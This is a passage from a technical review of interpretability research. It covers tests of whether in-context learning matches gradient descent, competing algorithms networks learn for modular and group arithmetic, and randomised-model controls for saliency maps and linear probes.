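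The attention maps give more support to Dai and colleagues. The trained model scores much higher than the untrained one on SST5 and higher by a smaller margin on Subj, while scores on the other three datasets are close. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well on similarity as trained ones, which is true on average for attention outputs but not for attention maps. The comparison also omits the sixth dataset, AGNews, on which the trained model had its highest attention-map score, 0.50.

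If an untrained model scores as well as the trained one, the score no longer supports the claim, but the tie doesn't refute it. Deutch and colleagues call their result strong evidence against the claim. The low similarities may be a better argument against it, since two runs of the same procedure should score close to 1.

### Why unrelated changes can score 1/4

One of the corrections concerns attention outputs. Before subtracting the original output, Dai and colleagues rescaled every output to length 1. Deutch and colleagues show that this can make unrelated changes look similar:

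1. Let z be the original attention output. Suppose in-context learning changes it to z + r and finetuning changes it to z + r′, where r and r′ are independent random noise.
2. In a space with many dimensions, z, r and r′ are nearly at right angles to one another, so the true similarity of the changes is about 0.
3. Choose noise with |r|² = |r′|² = 3|z|². By Pythagoras, z + r and z + r′ both have length √(1 + 3)|z| = 2|z|.
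4. After rescaling, the measured change for in-context learning is (z + r)/2|z| − z/|z| = (r − z)/2|z|. For finetuning it is (r′ − z)/2|z|.
5. Both changes now contain −z. The product (r − z) · (r′ − z) is |z|², and each bracket has length 2|z|, so the cosine similarity is |z|²/(2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4.

The factor of 3 keeps the numbers simple. If |r|² = m|z|² in general, the same steps give a similarity of

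½(1 − 1/√(1 + m))

which is about 0.15 for noise as long as z itself and approaches 0.5 for very large noise. The score therefore depends partly on how large the changes are. Without the rescaling, the trained model's average over the six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102. It did not fall to zero, so the rescaling explains some of the original similarity but not all of it.

The other correction compares how the attention maps changed instead of the maps themselves. The maps already had a similarity of 0.34 before any finetuning, so most of the original score came from the starting point both methods shared.

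Deutch and colleagues also point out that in-context learning can change a layer's output only through information from earlier layers, while ordinary gradient descent adjusts each layer using errors passed back from later ones. They tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction of the next word. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention maps. They could not rule out that the increase came from the larger updates this version makes.

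### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for a property on which in-context learning and gradient descent should differ. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't matter. In-context learning depends on order because a language model reads from left to right. If the two were the same algorithm, they would be equally sensitive to order.

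Shen and colleagues put eight news examples into ten different orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more with in-context learning than with standard gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to the work of Dai and colleagues, who trained on one example at a time, which makes order matter. Shen and colleagues did test SGD and Adam, two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, and found them much less sensitive to it than in-context learning. But they trained for 200 passes over the examples, whereas Dai and colleagues made only one, so their test doesn't rule out Dai and colleagues' claim.

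They also distinguish the claim that some transformer can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt from the claim that ordinary language models do so. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) give evidence for the first claim by constructing weights with which one simplified attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. Here gradient descent adjusts a small regression model represented inside the transformer, whereas Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights.

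According to Shen and colleagues, such a construction at LLaMA's size would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. This mismatch rules out those exact weights, but it is weaker evidence against the algorithm, because the same computation can have dense weights if the network represents its activations in a rotated set of directions.

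Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. *Learning without training* (2025) still lists implicit gradient descent as a prominent explanation of in-context learning. It also describes a 2022 finding that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones often reduces performance only a little. This favours a rival account, in which the examples mostly indicate which already learned task to perform, because random labels would give gradient descent little to learn from.

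### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic should be easier to match with an algorithm, because researchers can check every input and read every weight. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They worked out an algorithm from the weights of one main model.

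The network turns each number into a position on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network then adds the angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine. Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. One frequency gives nearby answers almost the same score, so the network adds up the scores from several.

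*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found wave patterns of three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention, and confirmed their account by deleting components. This is much better evidence than matching outputs because it includes intermediate steps. But a different algorithm can use the same wave patterns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing the training settings could produce networks with a qualitatively different mechanism.

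They call the algorithm above the Clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line at angle w(a + b)/2, so it also reveals the sum. But its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which gives the answer c a score of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score, unlike the Clock's, depends on the difference between the two numbers. If the points for the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and gives little information about the sum. For k = 1, the first factor in the score is 1 when adding 28 and 28 but about 0.01 when adding 0 and 56, although both sums are 56. Other frequencies can make up for this, so a Pizza network can still answer every question correctly.

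Whether two solutions count as different algorithms depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that one abstract algorithm covers the different solutions that networks find for modular addition. Distinguishing a network that multiplies coordinates from one that takes a midpoint still requires a more detailed description. A claim of strong equivalence therefore has to specify which steps must correspond.

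### Permutations, cosets and multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account to other *groups*. A group is a set of things that can be combined in pairs and undone, such as the ways to shuffle five cards. Mathematicians can represent each element g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) summarises the proposed algorithm in three steps:

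1. The network turns the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its MLP multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c, and takes the *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

For modular addition, each matrix is a rotation, and this becomes the Clock.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposed a different algorithm for networks trained on permutations. It uses *cosets*, which are sets of related elements, such as all the shuffles of five cards that move the first card to the third position. If shuffle b moves the first card to the second position, and shuffle a moves the card in the second position to the third, then doing b and then a moves the first card to the third position. A network can work this out without multiplying matrices,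 and it can identify the right shuffle by combining several such partial facts.

The two accounts predict many of the same observations. In the card example, if ρ(g) is the matrix that reorders a list of five items as g does, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position. A network that counts matching positions would therefore give the same scores as one that multiplies the matrices and takes the trace. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link and conclude that most of the evidence Chughtai and colleagues gave also fits coset circuits.

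The accounts differ over whether the network ever calculates the matrix product. Stander and colleagues found no sign that it did, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also report evidence that fits cosets but not the matrix algorithm as they understand it. This evidence matters more than the failure to find a product, because they may have looked for the product in the wrong form.

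A network can seem not to match a known rule because of the researcher's choice of coordinates. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they analysed the networks with the wrong kind of wave. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶ = 1. Multiplying numbers means adding exponents, so the network can apply the clock algorithm for addition to the exponents. Using waves defined on the exponents, the paper finds only a few frequencies and neurons that cluster cleanly by frequency.

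### Brackets without a stack

Mathematics can sometimes show how many solutions a task has. To check nested brackets of several types, a program usually adds each opening bracket to the end of a list, called a *stack*, and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. A researcher might expect a transformer to work similarly, by attending to the last unclosed bracket.

Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers to generate such bracket strings and found that their attention typically did not look like a stack. They also proved that, with a simplified first layer, a two-layer transformer can predict strings of any length as well as possible if and only if its attention satisfies a *balance* condition. Roughly, the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket must cancel, so that only unclosed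 brackets affect the prediction. For strings of limited depth and length, approximate balance is enough.

Many attention patterns meet the balance condition, and while some look like a stack, many do not. A network can therefore do the task without a given head looking like a stack, and an unreadable attention pattern is not evidence that the network failed to learn the task. Wen and colleagues direct this criticism at "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time. Networks trained to satisfy the condition more closely also did better on longer strings.

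These networks are small, and the proof depends on the simplified first layer. The proof also shows which solutions can work but does not establish which ones training will find. Training may favour some solutions, which could explain why Li and colleagues were able to predict from attention which bracket rule a model would follow.

### Orbits without the law of gravity

A rule that fits the data can differ greatly from the law that produced them. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits before Newton explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on planetary motion learns a description of the orbits, like Kepler's, or Newton's force law.

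The model predicted orbits very accurately. To find out whether it had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues used an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of data on a new task. Here the task was to predict the force on a planet. A model that already represented orbits in terms of Newtonian forces should be able to infer the correct law from a few examples. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions and got a formula that made no physical sense.

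*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, so a lack of data is an unlikely explanation. The result is strong evidence against inferring that a model has learned Newton's law because it predicts orbits accurately. It shows that the model doesn't readily generalise in terms of force, though the activations may still contain information about it. How a model generalises can matter in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores on such probes also did better when finetuned on new tasks that depend on the underlying law.

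### What a finite number of experiments can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask when experiments can settle a claim about how a network works. Their answer depends on the nearest mechanism for which the claim would be false. Let D be the average amount of information that one trial gives for telling the real mechanism from that rival, with the best choice of trials. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that wrongly confirms the claim with probability at most α needs an average of at least

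ln(1/α) / D

trials. With α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a D of 0.01 would mean at least 300 trials.

They built two tiny systems for which D is zero if the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. One has feedback between its four units, and the other is a simple chain. At a fixed delay, both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. Recording a single unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

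Networks with the same accuracy can differ internally. Researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they copied the activations of some hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the answer follow the copied activations more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

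They found similar differences in language models. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while each of five models with the same architecture needed two. In a test of recalling capital cities, three models from one family were at least 99.9% accurate, but one needed two heads and the others three.

These numbers are much smaller than the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit because He and colleagues studied a narrower question. They changed the heads only at the last token, where the heads carry the answer, and did not ask how the model had worked it out. Two models could also use the same algorithm but spread one step over different numbers of heads. The results therefore show that equally accurate models can differ in how many heads carry the answer, but not that the models follow different algorithms.

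In the largest experiment, He and colleagues wrote down 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" for seven language models and predicted how many interventions each test would need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The number of interventions depends mainly on how far the best set of heads is above the chosen threshold, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

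A common shortcut is to estimate a circuit's success rate on one batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. This wrongly confirmed 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point when the batch had 100 prompts, and 16% when it had 2,000. The paper's own method confirmed none in 3,600 tests.

### Tests that separate two rules

The best inputs for testing a rule are those on which a plausible rival rule gives a different answer. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make the same point about comparing language models with people. A model can fit human data well on average and still fail on the few comparisons that an experiment was designed to test. They recommend reporting those comparisons separately and running them on several models, because a match in one model shows only that a match is possible.

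Two algorithms that give the same final answers may still differ in other parts of their output. To distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, a researcher can choose pairs of numbers with the same sum but different gaps, such as 28 + 28 and 0 + 56, and compare the scores behind the answers. At a single frequency, a Clock network's scores should stay the same across these pairs, while a Pizza network's should shrink as the two numbers' points on the circle move apart.

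If no output separates the rules, the researcher has to intervene on a variable that only one of them uses. Of Li and colleagues' two bracket rules, only the nesting rule needs to remember whether the closing brackets were ever ahead. The strings "()()" and "())(" both have equal numbers, and in the second the closing brackets get ahead after the third character. A researcher could:

1. find the activations that seem to record whether the closing brackets were ever ahead,
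2. run the model on "()()" and copy in those activations from a run on "())(",
3. check whether the answer changes from valid to invalid.

The nesting rule predicts the change, but the rule that only counts brackets predicts no change because the two strings have the same bracket counts. Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they replaced "Texas" with "California".

If the answer doesn't change, the researcher may simply have copied the wrong activations. A changed answer can also mislead if the search for the activations was too flexible, since some methods for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed even on random weights. To guard against this, the researcher can use a held-out test and also copy activations between strings that agree on this variable, which should leave the answer unchanged.

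The results may also fit neither rule, as with GPT-2 small's errors when both names appeared twice. The researcher can then reject both rules, and any new rule must explain the results on those inputs.

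## Randomised models as a control for saliency maps

Researchers can study which parts of an input affected a network's output without knowing what algorithm the network follows. For image classifiers, they usually use a saliency map. Researchers long judged new kinds of map mostly by eye, and Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that five popular improvements on the basic method all appeared without a quantitative evaluation. A natural control is to draw the same map for a randomised model. Researchers have since used random networks to check probes and sparse autoencoders too.

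### How a gradient map works

An image classifier gives each class a score S. The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel xᵢ, the gradient

∂S/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation starts from the score and works backwards through the layers (*backpropagation*), so one pass gives a value for every pixel. If a model had only two inputs and the score was 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the map would be (3, −0.5) for any input.

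Gradient maps of real networks look noisy, and researchers have proposed many alternatives:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradients of a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- *Guided Backpropagation* sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures.
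- *GradCAM* uses the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. *Guided GradCAM* multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these methods on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

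The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers, then did the same to each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. Another version of the test randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. Both versions compared the saliency map after each randomisation with the original.

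For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

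Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps in several ways. They calculated the rank correlation between the maps' pixel values, with and without their signs. They also used SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images look, and compared the directions of local edges.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not visibly change, however many layers were random. In the shuffled-label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

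The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. After several steps of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the maps. The correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included. Whether GradCAM passed also depended on the measure, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's.

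### Why a random network can draw a bird

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Viewers who see the outline of a bird may take it as an explanation of the answer "bird", although the same outline would appear whatever the network had learned.

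A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides a 3 × 3 filter of random weights across a grey image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest to get its score. Each pixel away from the border falls under the filter at nine positions, so its gradient is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉

where the w's are the filter's weights and each a is 1 if the filter's result at that position was positive and 0 if it was negative. In a uniform area, the a's are all 1 or all 0, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, so the edge stands out.

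Maps from methods that multiply by the input can resemble the image for a simpler reason. The background pixels of an MNIST image are zero, so multiplying the image by pure noise leaves the background blank and the digit visible.

### Maps that lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained why some methods barely depend on the upper layers. They studied methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including Guided Backpropagation and the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) family. Several of these pass only positive values backwards, so each layer in effect multiplies the values by a matrix with no negative entries. A long chain of such multiplications gradually erases the differences between starting values.

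Suppose a network has two units per layer, and each step back turns the values (r₁, r₂) into

(⅔r₁ + ⅓r₂, ⅓r₁ + ⅔r₂)

An explanation of "cat" starts from (1, 0) and one of "dog" from (0, 1). After one layer, these become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two maps are nearly the same. Randomising the upper layers only changes the values that enter the lower part of the chain, so it also has little effect on the map. Ordinary gradients avoid this convergence because they keep the negative weights.

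Sixt and colleagues proved that the differences vanish under fairly general conditions and confirmed this on real networks. For one picture, a common version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, the only modified method that passed, lets positive and negative values influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed, as their theory predicted. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, which is that it tends to reconstruct the input, as indicated by a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018) that Sixt and colleagues cite.

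They also found a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used. The bug kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. The original paper therefore overstated the method's failure, because Guided Backpropagation largely ignores the upper layers but does respond to the lower ones.

Such maps may still be useful. Sixt and colleagues suggest that local low-level features may be enough to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that modified methods have detected spurious correlations, and argues that their maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than each pixel's importance. On either account, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

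### Could a good map stay the same?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. At least four of them helped invent LRP, one of the methods that did poorly on the test, but readers can check their arguments independently.

If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after those upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose half of the activations entering a random layer are at least five times as large as the other half. By a theorem in the paper, when the large ones raise a unit's activation, the chance that the small ones raise it at least as much is no more than about 6%. Many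 networks also have *skip connections*, which carry activations unchanged past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed correlated with the original scores.

They also report that a different test reverses the ranking. They blurred the 30 patches that each map marked as most important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. But the comparison left out an edge detector, which might also have done well, since blurring an object's outline probably harms most classifiers.

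The argument about lower layers is sound, but it applies only while some layers keep their trained weights. It also doesn't explain why the cat and dog maps match, because Sixt and colleagues produced both from the same intact network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that even when every weight is random, the task itself can make a random network's saliency map match a trained network's. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of the random network may do the same. In that case, the match doesn't show that the saliency method is faulty.

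To separate these explanations, they designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from a chosen set of classes. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects when the network was random, but only the espresso when it had been trained on the task. In another task, the same image of a digit and an added shape produced different maps depending on whether the network had learned to name the digit or the shape.

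Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation. Their evidence is example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. This evidence also fits Sixt and colleagues' explanation, because training changes the lower layers too, and those changes may be enough to make the maps differ from those of a fully random network.

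These objections limit when failing the randomisation test counts against a method. If a method produces the same map for the trained network and a fully randomised one, on images where the trained network must pick out one thing among several, its maps can't explain what the network learned. A high similarity score on MNIST with only the top layer randomised is much weaker evidence against the method.

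### Noise passes easily

The test can also be too lenient. Binder and colleagues point out that SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The test counts this as strong sensitivity to the weights, so a method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which probably explains part of their success.

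Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects a map, but not as a way to rank methods that pass. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the ranking with two new versions of the test.

The first averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing the maps, which removes some of the noise. With this averaging, gradient methods lost part of their advantage. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the largest gap in structural similarity (SSIM) between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

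The second version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It groups the values in each map into bins and calculates the entropy, H, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly across the bins. The score is

(H for the random network − H for the trained network) / H for the trained network

A faithful map should become more disordered when the network is randomised, giving a positive score. An edge detector would score 0, because its map doesn't change. Pure noise should also score about 0, because it is equally disordered before and after, so this version fixes the main fault that Binder and colleagues identified.

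The new ranking reversed one of the original conclusions, placing Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. But the margins were small, and in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked below random maps. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test was never the best of the three in 16 comparisons, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The maps from every method they tried changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no check.

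### Random pixel rankings

A different control keeps the trained network and replaces the map with a random ranking of pixels. Blurring or deleting the top-ranked pixels and watching the network's accuracy fall is not quite enough, because accuracy may fall simply because the network has never seen such damaged images. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

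1. Rank the pixels of every image by their values in the saliency map.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Do the same with a random ranking.

If the map identifies the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than with the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels, because accuracy varies from one training run to the next. According to Sixt and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than the random ranking.

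*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It trained three networks for each combination of eight methods and five shares of pixels, 120 in total. Integrated Gradients again did poorly, while GradCAM and two versions of the paper's own method did best.

A map can do poorly on this test and still describe the original network correctly, because the test measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks. Suppose the original network recognised cats by their left ears and the map correctly marked the left ears. A new network could learn to use the right ears instead, and its accuracy would hardly fall.

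*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR consistently favours blurry maps. GradCAM's maps are coarse by design, so this bias may explain some of its good results on ROAR. Guided Backpropagation beats plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blur patches without retraining, but does worse than chance when Hooker and colleagues remove pixels and retrain. A researcher who reports only one of these tests can therefore make the method look good or bad.

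### How researchers use the tests now

Randomisation has become a routine check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the standard measures of an explanation's fidelity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the entropy version to classifiers of satellite and aerial images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, still gives Guided Backpropagation as its example of a method that fails.

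Some recent papers have responded to the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every convolutional and linear layer and leaves out SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. Others keep the older design. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and relies on SSIM, though it acknowledges the shortcomings and treats the test as a supplement to others. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers, using 32 images and a single seed. Ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one, which complicates its comparison of networks of different sizes.

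The choice of measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer for medical images that produces its own map of important patches. After full randomisation, the ranking of the patches correlated negatively with the original ranking, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Yet the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the values are positive. Two unrelated maps whose values average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. Integrated Gradients, whose values can be negative, had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.628.

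Several newer methods pass the randomisation test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that the structure in its maps disappears once a single layer is randomised, whether randomisation starts from the top or the bottom. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a new image classifier also change a great deal under randomisation, and the paper interprets this as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

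A saliency map can depend entirely on a network's weights and still contain no information about which pixels mattered. For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a map, which would change completely when the weights changed. To find out whether a map is right, researchers need a positive control with a known answer, such as the paired images that Yona and Greenfeld built. Even then, Chaszczewicz cautions that a method that recovers the known answer on an artificial dataset may not do so on the data people care about.

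## Untrained models and arbitrary labels as controls for probes

Random networks are a clearer control for probes than for saliency maps, because the researcher compares two accuracies instead of two pictures. To train a linear probe for parts of speech, a researcher:

1. runs labelled sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the list of activations h for each word,
2. trains a table of weights A and a list of constants b so that the scores Ah + b are highest for the right label,
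3. measures how often the highest score is right on sentences the probe did not train on.

Some researchers use a more flexible probe, a small MLP with one or two hidden layers between the activations and the scores.

If the probe gets 97% of words right, the accuracy may come from any of three sources:

- *The model's learned computation.* The model may have learned to work out a word's part of speech from the rest of the sentence.
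- *The input embeddings.* An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word before the first layer. If it identifies the word "the", it also gives away that the word is a determiner.
- *The probe's own learning.* The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, for instance by memorising the usual tag of each word.

A probe can get most part-of-speech tags right by memorising words. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, calculated that giving every word its most frequent tag is right 89.9% of the time on a standard collection of newspaper text. A probe with 97% accuracy is therefore only about 7 points better than a lookup table.

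Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how accurate the probe can be without anything the model learned in training. Training the probe on arbitrary labels shows how much the probe can learn by itself.

### Sentences in an untrained encoder

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They trained MLP probes on ten tasks, with 100,000 sentences for each. One encoder, BiLSTM-max, reads the sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's highest value across all the words.

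Their untrained version of this encoder had random weights but used the same word embeddings as the trained versions. The embeddings came from fastText, a separate system already trained on a large amount of text. Conneau and colleagues also tested a simple average of the embeddings, which ignores word order. The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the tasks.

| What the probe had to tell | Most common answer | Average of embeddings | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
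|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Whether a random word has replaced the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| The sentence's main phrases, in order | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

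A probe on the trained encoder predicts tense much better than guessing, but a probe on the average of the embeddings does just as well, so neither training nor the encoder itself is responsible. The probe could not have memorised the tense of particular main verbs, because no main verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences. It could instead rely on the most common tense in the sentence, which matched the main verb's tense in 95.2% of the test sentences.

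Most of the probe's accuracy at detecting swapped words comes from the architecture. Averaging embeddings discards word order, but a random network still mixes each word with its neighbours in a fixed way, and the probe can detect the result. Training added only 3 points on this task. It added 10 points on the order of the main phrases, which is better evidence that the encoder learned some grammar.

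The result for replaced words is harder to explain. Conneau and colleagues suspected some bias in the architecture beyond its sensitivity to position, but could not identify it. In their comparison, people judged 62% of the sentences to be intact, while the probe on the untrained encoder classed 83% as altered. They found no clear reason for the probe's errors.

These baselines apply only to this architecture. On the main-phrases task, a convolutional encoder scored 47.5% untrained and 77.6% after training on translation, a gain of 30 points instead of 10. A researcher who used a baseline from a different kind of network could therefore greatly overstate or understate what a model had learned.

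### Giving the probe fewer labels

A trained network may have learned a lot even if a probe performs only slightly better on it than on an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, on several tasks and compared them with LSTMs whose weights, including the embeddings, were random. They repeated the comparison with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences.

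They tested parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 finer labels that describe how each word combines with the words around it. The trained network in the table is a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Share of the probe's training sentences | Parts of speech: most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained | Supertags: most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
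| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
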